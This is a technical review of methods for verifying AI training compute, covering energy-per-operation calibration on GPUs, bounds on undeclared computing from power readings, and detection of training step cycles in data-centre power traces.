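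The figures in the table include the chip's overhead during the work, because Kimpson and colleagues divided the total energy by the total number of operations. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of multiplications within a fixed ten-second window to find how much energy each additional operation used. For FP16 zeros, each additional operation used 0.77 pJ, compared with 1.16 pJ when they included overhead. A verifier who has already subtracted overhead from the total energy should use the lower figure. Dividing by the higher one would subtract the overhead twice and miss about a third of the operations.

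Matrix multiplication also uses less energy per operation than some of the other work in a real model. Kimpson and colleagues tested one layer of a language model on real text, using INT8 for most of its multiplications and FP16 for attention. Each additional operation used 2.54 pJ in one version of the test and 3.21 pJ in another. Both figures exclude overhead, yet they are higher than the highest figure for FP16 multiplication in the table, probably partly because models also need operations that the chip's matrix circuits can't do, such as rescaling numbers. Karfakis and colleagues put the energy of a 16-bit operation on the A100's general-purpose circuits at 13 pJ, about 18 times that of a matrix operation.

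### Estimators calibrated on known jobs

Another approach is to run jobs with known operation counts, record their energy and fit a conversion rate to the results. One researcher has tried this in two experiments on small machines. The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board NVIDIA computer that draws at most 25 watts, and the second used two V100s, data-centre GPUs from the generation before the A100.

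The test jobs trained small transformers on random tokens. Software counted the operations from the sizes of the matrices, which gave the true total for each job. The basic estimator subtracts everything that isn't arithmetic and divides the remaining energy by a fixed cost per operation:

operations = (E − e_m × D − e_n × L − P_o × t) ÷ e_op

E is the energy used above the idle level, D the amount of data moved to and from memory, L the amount sent between the GPUs, and t the job's duration. Calibration sets the other values. e_m is the energy needed to move a unit of data to or from memory, e_n the energy needed to send a unit between GPUs, P_o the overhead of running any job, and e_op the energy per operation. The Jetson has only one GPU, so its version of the equation had no term for L.

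On the Jetson, 21 job configurations kept the GPU active at least 80% of the time. The researcher calibrated the estimator on 14 of them, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the splits the estimate for at least one test job was off by more than 10%.

The V100 experiment was larger, with 88 configurations that had between 3 and 32 layers and sequences of 128 to 4,096 tokens, and also varied in width and batch size. The researcher ran each configuration ten times. In each of 200 rounds, the researcher calibrated the estimator on a random two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. All ten runs of a configuration were kept together, so no configuration was used for both calibration and testing in the same round.

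The median error was 15.1% with power, memory activity and GPU-to-GPU traffic as inputs, and 12.9% with power alone. The extra inputs may have increased the error because the memory reading gives only the fraction of time that the memory is active, not how much data it moves. Memory traffic also tends to rise and fall with arithmetic in similar jobs, which makes it hard for a fit to separate the energy each uses.

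A small neural network reduced the median error to 10.4%. It used the job's duration as well as all three signals, so the improvement doesn't come from power alone. That median is within the European Commission's 30% margin, but half of the configurations had larger errors. Many were off by more than 20% with the original three-input estimator.

Workloads designed to mislead the estimator raised its median error to about 25%.

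### Why calibration can beat the physical range

The median error is only 10% to 15%, even though the energy per FP16 operation can vary twofold on a single chip. The error is this small mainly because of the choice of workloads. Kimpson and colleagues looked for extremes, including matrices of zeros, which would not occur in real training. The V100 jobs all used FP16, the same training script and similar random data, and all of them kept the GPUs busy, so the number format was fixed and the data values probably varied little. A typical energy per operation, calibrated on jobs of this kind, was therefore enough to estimate the operations in more of them.

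Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, show that MFU predicts power more accurately when the calibration is narrower. They measured power and MFU in almost 3,000 short training runs on six models of GPU. When they fitted a single straight line for each GPU, predictions of power from MFU were typically off by about 10%. When they fitted a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size, the error fell to about 1%. The 1% figure is optimistic because they measured the error on the same runs they used to fit the lines.

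A verifier would estimate MFU from power rather than power from MFU, which magnifies the errors. On the A100, power rose by 4.49 watts for each percentage point of MFU. At the largest batch size, the chip averaged 307 watts and an MFU of 28%. The single-line fit had an average error of 11%, which at that power is about 34 watts, or 7.5 percentage points of MFU. The verifier's estimate of the operation rate could therefore easily be wrong by a quarter.

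The error is larger still at a batch size of one, where memory limits the work. The A100's MFU was only 0.4%, but the chip drew 189 watts, more than 60% of what it drew at the largest batch size. A conversion rate from efficient training would greatly overestimate the number of operations. Enskat and Wiesner expect the same problem when a model generates text, and suggest adding a measurement of memory traffic. Adding one made the V100 estimator slightly worse, but all of its test jobs kept the GPUs busy, so the result doesn't show whether it would help with inference.

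### Newer chips and mixed formats

A calibration seems to transfer well between chips of the same model. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their key measurements on three more A100s and got results within 2% to 3% of each other. A verifier might therefore need to calibrate only a few chips from a large cluster, if the operator ran every chip in it with the same settings.

Converting energy into operations requires a different rate for each GPU model. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses 0.52 pJ per 16-bit matrix operation for the H100 and 0.70 pJ for the A100. Applying the A100's figure to the arithmetic energy of an H100 would undercount the operations by about a quarter. Enskat and Wiesner likewise found that each of their six GPUs needed its own fitted line.

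Even on one new chip, the energy per operation isn't a single number. When Liu and colleagues tested a fixed value for large matrix calculations on the B200, the error averaged 5.9% and reached 25%. Their own model's error averaged 0.7%, but it needs counts of events inside the chip, such as how many bytes crossed each data path. A meter can't measure these events, and the operator controls the counters that record them.

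Calibration conditions also matter. *Wattchmen* (2026) estimates the energy of each type of instruction from short test programs. When Liu and colleagues applied that method to B200s running at their power limit, it overestimated energy by 21%, because the test programs had run at a higher clock speed and therefore a higher voltage.

Mixed formats are probably the hardest part of applying these results to current training. Neither the A100 experiments nor the V100 estimator covered FP8 or FP4, and much modern training combines one of those formats with BF16. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 3,850 trillion operations per second in FP4 on a B200 and 1,913 trillion in FP8. If the chip draws similar power in both formats, an FP4 operation uses about half as much energy as an FP8 operation.

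In a run that mixes formats, the average energy per operation depends on the share of operations in each. Suppose a BF16 operation uses twice the energy of an FP8 one. A run with 90% of its operations in FP8 and the rest in BF16 would average 1.1 times the energy of an FP8 operation, and a run with 50% would average 1.5 times. A verifier who calibrated on the first run and applied the result to the second would overestimate the second run's operations by 36%, and couldn't detect the error from the energy total alone.

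If the operator provides an accurate description of the job, a verifier may be able to predict its energy use without fitting a model to similar jobs. Karfakis and colleagues calculate how many operations and memory transfers a job requires, then multiply each count by the published energy per operation or transfer. Their predictions for training on two to eight A100s were off by 3.0% on average. A verifier without a description would have to infer the work from the energy, and many different jobs could use the same total.

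None of these experiments used more than eight GPUs, and nearly all the energy readings came from the chips' own sensors. Enskat and Wiesner compared two GPUs' own readings with those from external power meters. The two rose and fell together almost exactly, with a constant gap for the power used by the rest of the computer. A verifier could subtract a constant gap, but in a large cluster network traffic, cooling and power smoothing would make the gap vary over time.

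The most promising calibration probably uses the operator's own job. A verifier could run a sample of the declared training on trusted chips of the same model, measure its energy per operation and apply that rate to the full run. The sample would need to use the same data, formats and power settings as the original, and the verifier would have to repeat the measurement whenever the operator changed any of them.

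## How much undeclared computing an energy reading leaves possible

A calibrated energy reading still leaves a range of possible operation counts, and undeclared work could fit inside that range. In their energy study, Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of undeclared work that a total energy reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could have computed in the same period. They call this share β (beta). If β were 0.1, undeclared work could take up a tenth of the machine's capacity while the reading still looked normal.

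A verifier therefore wants β to be small. For an A100 whose declared work is in FP16, the worst-case β is 1.16, which is more than the machine's whole capacity. Several more pieces of information would lower it to 0.059, but some of them are not yet available to anyone.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can trust the meter, and they ignore random noise because it averages out over a long recording. They also assume that the declared work really ran, in the number format the operator declared. A power meter can't confirm this. If the declared work had not run, all the energy set aside for it could have gone into something else, and β would be too low.

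The verifier could check the declared work by re-running parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying deep-learning training, shows how this might work. Whoever trains the model divides the run into short segments, saves the model's state at the start and end of each, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of those records. A random draw, which nobody could have predicted when the fingerprint was published, then selects the segments to check. For each one, the verifier restores the saved starting state, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the recorded end state. If 5% of the segments were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

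Re-running declared work may not reproduce its results exactly, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips, or even on the same chip twice. Baker and colleagues say that in some training experiments the variation from hardware randomness was small compared with the signs of a false declaration. They also want the verifier to confirm that nobody could have produced the records without doing the work, but think it unclear which tests would be enough. A verifier that combines re-running with power readings must also check how much computing the declared work used, because a correct result alone doesn't show this.

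### The energy limit and the free-time limit

The total energy has three parts:

E = r_d × C_d + r_u × C_u + E₀

C_d and C_u are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, r_d and r_u are the average energy per operation of each kind, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier knows E from the meter and C_d from the declaration, but has only a range for the other quantities.

An honest job could use as much as r_high × C_d + E₀,high, where "high" marks the top of each range. The verifier can't object to a reading at or below that level. Only a higher one is suspicious, since extra work can only add energy. But the declared job may really have used as little as r_low × C_d + E₀,low. The difference is energy that the verifier cannot assign to anything in particular:

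unassigned energy = (r_high − r_low) × C_d + (E₀,high − E₀,low)

Dividing this by r_min, the least energy that an undeclared operation could use, gives the largest number of undeclared operations the energy would allow. Dividing again by C_max, the machine's capacity at its peak in the declared format, turns that number into a share:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_min + (E₀,high − E₀,low) ÷ (r_min × C_max)

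Here h is C_d ÷ C_max, the declared utilisation. It counts hardware operations, so it corresponds to HFU, not MFU. The energy limit rises linearly with h from a small value set by the overhead, because more declared work brings more uncertainty about how much energy that work used.

Undeclared work also needs time on the machine. At peak speed, the declared work would occupy a share h of the period and leave 1 − h free. If the chip can do γ times as many operations per second in another number format, then

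free-time limit = (1 − h) × γ

This limit falls as h rises, and reaches zero when the declared work fills the machine.

Undeclared work has to stay within both limits, so β at any given utilisation is the smaller of the two. At low utilisation the smaller limit is energy, because little of it is unassigned. As utilisation rises, unassigned energy grows but the free time in which to use it shrinks, until time becomes the smaller limit. The worst case for the verifier is the utilisation at which the two limits are equal, where β is largest.

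### How the A100 figure comes to 1.16

For declared FP16 work, Kimpson and colleagues use the range they measured for matrix multiplication, 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. They set r_min to 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the 95% confidence range from their ten-second-window experiment, in which each additional INT8 operation used 0.53 pJ.

Overhead ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, and allowing for a 5% meter error at each end widens that range to 41.2 watts. The remaining inputs are NVIDIA's published peaks of 312 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 624 trillion in INT8.

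Slope of the energy limit: (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14

Overhead term: 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 × 10^12 per second) = 0.26

Capacity ratio: γ = 624 ÷ 312 = 2

The limits are equal when

2.14h + 0.26 = 2 × (1 − h)

which gives h = 0.42 and β = 2 × 0.58 = 1.16.

| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Free-time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
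| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

Over an hour, an A100 at its FP16 peak could do 1.12 × 10^18 operations. A declared job at 42% utilisation does 4.7 × 10^17. Uncertainty about the energy per operation leaves about 515,000 joules unassigned, and uncertainty about overhead leaves another 148,000. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that energy could power 1.3 × 10^18 more operations, or 1.16 times the chip's hourly maximum in FP16.

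β can exceed 1 because C_max counts FP16 operations, while the undeclared work could be in a faster format. In this example the free 58% of the hour is enough for 1.16 hours' worth of FP16 operations, because the chip does INT8 operations twice as fast. An INT8 operation is less precise than an FP16 one, so a β of 1.16 doesn't mean that a second training run of the declared kind could have fitted into the hour.

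The worst case also occurs at an ordinary level of utilisation. Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3, so a well-run cluster could easily be near the worst case. At an MFU of 20%, the average for NVIDIA's everyday training jobs, β would be 0.69.

If the verifier could assume that any undeclared work was also in FP16, β would fall to 0.66, with the worst case at 34% utilisation. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the concern is secret training of a frontier model, because they don't regard INT8 as a workable format for pretraining. Their argument is weaker for the A100's successors. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8, and allowing for undeclared FP8 work would bring the capacity ratio on an H100 back to 2.

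Kimpson and colleagues showed in matched runs on an A100 that a normal-looking energy reading can leave at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity in doubt. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

### What further knowledge is worth

The verifier can lower β by narrowing any of the ranges in the formula. Each row below also assumes the knowledge in the rows above it.

| What the verifier also knows | β | What has to be true |
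|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in FP16 | 1.16 | The verifier can check the declaration |
| Its energy per operation, from re-running it | 0.34 | The verifier knows the chip's clock speed and memory use, and has very similar hardware |
| Undeclared work would resemble a measured transformer layer | 0.071 | Nobody would run anything that used less energy per operation |
| The chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 | The chip was busy throughout the period |

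A verifier who re-runs part of the declared work on trusted chips, using the operator's actual data, can measure its energy per operation directly. The uncertainty in energy per operation then shrinks from the range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ, which gives a β of 0.34. With the 2% to 3% spread they measured between A100s, β would be 0.29 to 0.32. A difference of 0.2 pJ, which they suggest for chips from different vendors, would raise β to about 0.54.

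Even a perfect re-run would leave β at 0.26, because it would tell the verifier nothing about overhead.

The main obstacle is clock speed. Voltage changes with clock speed, so the energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5 if the verifier re-runs the job at a different speed than the operator used. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a verifier who doesn't know the operator's clock speed would still face a β of about 1 after re-running the work, hardly better than before.

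They describe three ways a verifier could learn the chip's clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the verifier can authenticate, the data centre could fix it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the radio waves that a circuit emits at its operating frequency. No verifier can use any of these today. A verifier that knew the clock speed could work out the voltage from the chip's specifications.

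A chip at its power limit, like the B200 that Liu and colleagues tested, runs faster or slower depending on the program, so even a cooperative operator might struggle to name a single clock speed. A record of the speed over time would be more useful than one declared number.

The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying matrices of zeros, which produces nothing of value. To restrict the undeclared work to useful computation, Kimpson and colleagues replaced that figure with 2.53 pJ, the lower limit from their tests of a language-model layer on real text. Each unassigned joule then allows about a fifth as many operations, and β falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

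This is the largest proportional drop in the table and the one with the least evidence. The verifier can't observe undeclared work, so it has to assume how much energy such work would use. Kimpson and colleagues tested only two configurations of one layer and don't claim that all useful computing uses at least this much energy. If better software halved the energy per operation, β would roughly double, to 0.14.

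The lowest overhead reading came from a cold card before any program had loaded. A card that is working throughout the period, with its data in memory, can't be in that state. Leaving out such readings narrows the overhead range from 41.2 watts wide to 31.3 and lowers β from 0.071 to 0.059.

Once a verifier has re-run the work, overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. A trusted direct reading of overhead would cut the range to about 8.5 watts, the meter's assumed error, and β to 0.030. That reading would help little if the verifier hadn't re-run the work, because the energy per declared operation would still be the main source of uncertainty.

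### How well the figures would hold up

All the measurements come from one GPU model, with one driver version, on one cluster. The formula applies to any chip, but the measured values don't, because a newer chip uses different amounts of energy for the same operations and supports more number formats. A higher capacity ratio would raise the free-time limit.

The most important missing measurement is the voltage range, which Kimpson and colleagues had to assume. Their chip stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, but *EnergAIzer* (2026), a study of software that predicts GPU power, reports measurements on an A100 from 510 to 1,410 MHz. If a lower voltage cut the bottom of the declared range by the assumed factor of 1.5, from 1.10 to 0.73 pJ, β would rise from 1.16 to about 1.28. It would rise further if undeclared operations also used less energy. Someone with permission to set the clock could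 measure this directly.

The energy readings came from the chip's own counter, whereas a real verifier would use an external meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so Kimpson and colleagues used the 5% it gives for power readings on much older GPUs. Other studies have found that built-in readings need care. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested the sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, compared them with an external power meter, and proposed a standard procedure for getting accurate results. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source measuring device, found that one NVIDIA card's instantaneous readings agreed reasonably well with the device but were too infrequent to show fine detail. The same card's older, averaged reading was unsuitable for measuring a single short program. Timing matters less for β, because each matrix-multiplication test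 lasted about a second and a half and repeated the same work throughout.

An external meter would solve the problem of trust but would probably widen the overhead range, because its reading would include losses in power conversion and perhaps cooling. If these added another 50 watts of uncertainty per chip, the best figure in the table would double, from 0.059 to about 0.12, and the figure for re-running alone would rise from 0.34 to 0.64. A meter close to the GPU is therefore much more useful for this purpose than one at the building's switchboard.

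Other simplifications make β too high. Kimpson and colleagues set each unknown quantity to the value that leaves the most room for undeclared work, but perhaps no real job can reach all those values at once. They also calculate free time from the published peaks, which real programs don't reach. Their own fastest multiplications ran at 247 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 308 trillion in INT8. With those speeds in place of the published ones, β would be 0.91. Overstating β is the safer mistake for a verifier, but it makes power readings look less useful than they may be.

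There is no version of β for a whole data centre. Each chip has its own utilisation and free time, so the total undeclared computing possible depends on how the operator spreads the declared work across thousands of chips that share power supplies and cooling. Multiplying the result for one A100 by the number of chips would give only a rough estimate.

### Weak alone, more useful in combination

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power draw constrains undeclared computing "only weakly on its own", and their numbers support this. Even at the lower end of the range, 0.41, undeclared computing could take up a large share of a machine. The case for using power readings in combination rests on the fall from 1.16 to 0.059. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a later paper by Kimpson, cites that fall as a reason to require operators to declare everything they run.

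Only part of the fall in β comes from new evidence. Re-running the work provides a measurement that lowers β to 0.34, or to 0.28 if the verifier can also rule out the coldest idle state. Getting below 0.1 requires an assumption about work the verifier has never observed. Even the re-run leaves β at about 1 while the operator's clock speed is unknown, so the realistic figure for a verifier today is much closer to the top of the table than to the bottom.

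It still makes sense to combine re-runs with energy metering, because a re-run can confirm that a declared job happened as described but gives no information about what else the chips did. An energy reading limits what else they could have done, but only if the verifier already knows how much energy the declared job should have used. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar combination. They expect that a power reading might only give the verifier several possibilities, such as one operation count if the chip was training and another if it was serving a model. The operator could then account for the chip's time by producing the results of one of them.

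In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that total computing is the right thing to measure. Cankaya is concerned with rules about which models may run and what people may use them for, and a count of training operations gives little information about either. The proposed system instead records fingerprints of the traffic entering and leaving the servers, then re-runs random samples of the work in a sealed environment inside the data centre. Its analogue sensors guard against leaks and don't measure computing. This is a good argument against relying on power readings to enforce those rules, but a weaker one against using them to enforce a plain cap on training compute, because the verifier then needs to know the total.

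Whether a given β is small enough for a compute cap depends on the size of the data centre. Ten thousand A100s at peak would take 37 days to do 10^25 operations. If β were the same for every chip, then with a β of 1.16 the energy readings couldn't rule out that much undeclared work in about a month. At 0.34, the undeclared work would take 109 days, which is still within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for a leading training run. At 0.059, it would take about 21 months, longer than any run they think likely. With a hundred thousand A100s, however, 10^25 undeclared operations would be possible in about nine weeks even at 0.059.

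A verifier could learn more from the same meter by using the whole power trace instead of just the total energy. Kimpson and colleagues treat energy per operation and overhead as free to change at any moment, which makes the timing of the power draw irrelevant to their count. Real chips are less flexible, because their power takes time to rise and fall and their clocks follow set rules. A declared schedule also fixes when each job should have been running. Nobody has yet worked out how far these constraints would lower β.

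## Detecting the training cycle in facility power

The rhythm of a data centre's power draw might show whether its chips were training a model or serving one, which its total energy use can't. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for a facility's power meter. In simulation, it almost always detected training runs that the operator had declared as inference. The main doubt is whether it would work as well on real training runs, because the published details of several large ones imply much slower steps than those simulated.

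### Why training leaves a line in the spectrum

A power spectrum shows how much of the variation in a trace occurs at each frequency. If power rises and falls once every two seconds, the spectrum has a narrow peak, called a line, at 0.5 Hz. Synchronous training produces a line at its step frequency because all the chips go through the heavy and light phases of each step together.

If the power draw of 10,000 GPUs swings by 300 watts each in unison, the facility's draw swings by 3 MW. When the GPUs swing independently, most of the swings cancel and the total varies by only about 30 kW, because the sum of independent swings grows with the square root of their number.

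Power changes abruptly between the two phases, so the spectrum also has harmonics, usually fainter lines at whole-number multiples of the step frequency.

Inference produces no such line because the chips have no common step. Kimpson and colleagues simulate text generation as noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz whose strength changes slowly, and add short bursts at random times for incoming prompts. They deliberately made this noise strong. It contains more power than training does in the range they search, but its peaks stand out only about a tenth as much. Real inference might fluctuate less, because a facility would run many independent copies of a model, whose fluctuations would partly cancel.

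A training line also drifts, because one slow GPU can slow down thousands of others, as Meta found with Llama 3. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies of production clusters in which overheating chips and congested networks cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Weather has a smaller effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes a daily variation of 1% to 2% in the run's throughput to midday heat.

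### How the detector follows the line

Kimpson and colleagues detect the training cycle with Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a spectral line as its frequency drifts. The simplest detector would compute one spectrum for the whole trace and look for a sharp peak, which works if the step frequency is constant. If the frequency drifts, the line's power spreads over many frequencies and the peak disappears.

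The detector cuts a 300-second trace into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half, and computes a spectrum for each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins in the search band of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.

Next, the detector compares each bin with the typical level in its own frame:

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln S_med(j)

S(k, j) is the power in bin k of frame j, and S_med(j) is the median across the band in that frame. An L of 2 means the bin has about 7.4 times the median power. Dividing by the median prevents a gradual rise in the site's overall load from looking like a line.

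Finally, the detector looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one bin in each:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames and k_j is the path's bin in frame j. The first sum is higher for a path that stays on bright bins. The second lowers the path's score by λ for every bin it moves between frames, and Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1. A path can therefore follow a slow drift, but jumping between unrelated bursts of noise adds little to its score.

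Here is a small example with invented values of L, for three bins and four frames:

| Frequency bin | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **2.1** |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.2 | 0.1 | **1.9** | 0.3 |
| 0.8750 Hz | **2.0** | **1.8** | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The values along the path in bold add up to 2.0 + 1.8 + 1.9 + 2.1 = 7.8. Subtracting a penalty of 2 for moving up two bins leaves 5.8, so the path's score is 5.8 ÷ 4 = 1.45. The best path that stays at one frequency is the bottom row, which scores 3.0 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

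With 23 bins and 36 frames there are 23^36 possible paths, far too many to check individually. Dynamic programming keeps only the best path to each bin in each frame. In the example, the best path to 0.8750 Hz in frame 2 has a running total of 3.8. Moving up to 0.9375 Hz in frame 3 subtracts a penalty of 1 and adds 1.9, for a total of 4.7. The best path to 0.9375 Hz in frame 2 has a total of 1.1, and would reach only 3.0 by staying there. The detector can discard the path that stays, because nothing in later frames could make it the better one.

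Even a trace that contains only noise has a best path, so the detector needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set it so that 1% of simulated traces without a main training run exceed it. One trace of pure inference scored 0.73, below a threshold of about 0.91.

### Results in simulation

The main experiment compared 200 simulated traces of a facility dominated by one training run with 200 in which inference replaced that run. Every trace also included four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together made up a tenth of the AI work's peak power. The detector therefore had to find a large training run among small ones.

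Kimpson and colleagues varied how far the main run's step frequency drifted. The tracker detected every run when the drift had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest value they tried. A simpler test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test, which needs evenly timed steps throughout the trace, never detected more than 3%, because the simulated steps vary in length by about 10% from one to the next.

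The tracker's advantage over the simpler test would depend on how much real runs drift. For a line at 1 Hz, a drift of 0.1 Hz is 10%, several times Llama 3's daily variation. A healthy run might be steady enough for the simpler test, and the tracker would help most when hardware was failing or the network was congested.

A false-alarm rate of 1% also sounds lower than it is. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a verifier who checked each one separately would get about three false alarms a day from every honest data centre. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated scores from facilities without a main training run, and calculate the share p that score at least as high. They then multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by

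1 ÷ (2√p)

and raise an alarm when the total passes 1,000. A window with an unusually low score roughly halves the total, and one in the top 1% multiplies it by 5. A score above all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two such windows in a row would be enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

When simulated operators tried to hide their training, the combined test still caught at least 87% of runs within a day. The most effective way of hiding training nearly doubled the compute needed in small-scale training tests.

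### What the meter must record

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the main experiment with slower meters and longer averaging. Detection stayed above about 90% only if the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

Averaging matters because a reading that covers a whole cycle includes both its high and low phases. For a cycle of frequency f and an averaging time τ, the fraction of the swing that remains is

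|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

Averaging power over half a second leaves 64% of a 1 Hz swing, and averaging over one second removes it. Across all simulated step frequencies, detection fell from 94% with half-second averaging to 32% with one-second averaging. Reducing the sampling rate from two readings a second to one cut detection from nearly 100% to 33%.

Two readings a second is a surprisingly low minimum. A meter normally needs at least two readings per cycle, and some of the simulated runs complete 1.5 steps a second, which would require three readings a second. The tracker can work with fewer because, at low sampling rates, a fast cycle appears in the data as a slower one, which the tracker detects. Some meters filter out fast cycles to prevent this effect. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the band.

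Detection also depends on how much of the cycle passes through the equipment between the chips and the meter. Detection fell to between 45% and 63% when the simulated power supply removed at least 90% of the variation around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, and power smoothing could have a similar effect.

Meta's existing meters fall short of this specification, because its rack readings are one-second averages and its power panels report even less often. Utilities have faster instruments. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes grid monitors that report 30 or 60 times a second. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, many of the protective relays on local power lines can also report up to 60 times a second, though substation communication links often can't carry that much data. A relay could instead calculate the strength of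 a spectral line itself and send only the result.

### Real training steps are often slower

The search band of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz covers steps that last between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues took the range of simulated step frequencies from Ko and Zhu's model, 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, and widened it by 0.2 Hz at each end. Ko and Zhu had chosen their range because grid-monitoring reports linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz, and they had no public measurements from the newest data centres to check it against.

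Meta published enough about Llama 3 to work out how long each training step took. For most of pretraining, each batch contained 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The largest model has 405 billion parameters. When it was trained on 16,384 H100s, each chip performed 400 trillion model operations a second. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) confirms this figure.

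Operations per step: 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.68 × 10^7 = 4.08 × 10^19

Operations per second: 16,384 × 4.00 × 10^14 = 6.55 × 10^18

Step time: 4.08 × 10^19 ÷ 6.55 × 10^18 = 6.2 seconds

The calculated step frequency is 0.16 Hz, about half the lowest frequency in the search band. The operation count behind this figure leaves out some of the operations in attention. NVIDIA's benchmark for the same model uses a fuller count of 2.17 × 10^16 operations per sequence, which gives a step of 6.8 seconds, or 0.15 Hz. Meta also trained on 8,192 chips for part of the run, and those steps would have taken about 12 seconds.

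Other jobs with known step times are also below the band:

| Training job | Chips | Step time | Step frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 6.2–6.8 s | 0.15–0.16 Hz | Calculated from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 H100 | 11.6–12.6 s | 0.08–0.09 Hz | Calculated from the same report |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | just under 20 s | 0.05 Hz | *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* |
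| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 16 H100 | 10.1–10.3 s | 0.10 Hz | *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* |
| An 8-billion-parameter Llama model | 8 H100 | 13.4 s | 0.07 Hz | The same study |
| Small image generator | 8 H100 | 16.1 s | 0.06 Hz | The same study |

These are only a few jobs, and steps may be shorter on larger clusters. If 100,000 H100s had trained Llama 3 with the same batch size and the same speed per chip, each step would have taken one second, which is in the middle of the search band. But developers with more chips often train larger models on larger batches, which lengthens the steps. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a study of the risk to power grids, assumes that steps last between one and ten seconds. The band covers only the fast end of that range.

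Cheerla and Yogarathnam also describe evidence of a real cycle inside the band. In a yearlong record from Dominion, a utility in Virginia, a data centre's power rose and fell at about 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook the cycle for grid instability. The review attributes it to the data centre's workload but doesn't identify the job.

The tracker might still detect a slow run by its harmonics. Llama 3's second harmonic would have been at about 0.32 Hz, just inside the band. For a simple on-off cycle whose heavy phase fills a share d of each step, the second harmonic has cos²(πd) times the power of the main line. Kimpson and colleagues assume that d is between 55% and 80%, which puts the second harmonic at 2% to 65% of the main line's power. They didn't test runs with step frequencies below the band, so their detection rates don't apply to Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3.

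### What a wider band would cost

A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. At 0.3 Hz, a 16-second frame contains nearly five cycles. To contain as many cycles of DeepSeek-V3's 20-second step, a frame would have to last almost 100 seconds. A five-minute trace would then provide only five overlapping frames instead of 36. Collecting 36 would take about half an hour, which is short compared with training runs that last for months.

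Longer frames also make a drifting line harder to follow. If frames are six times as long, the bins are one-sixth as wide and the frames start six times further apart. A path that moves one bin per frame can then follow drift only one thirty-sixth as fast. This should be enough for a slow line, which usually moves by fewer hertz for the same percentage change in speed, but the path could lose a fast one. The verifier would probably have to run two searches with different frame lengths, and raise the thresholds to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

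Slow training steps make metering easier. Averaging over one second erases a 1 Hz cycle but keeps about 96% of the amplitude of a 6.2-second cycle. Meta's rack readings could therefore be good enough to detect the cycle in a run like Llama 3, if the monitoring system recorded every reading.

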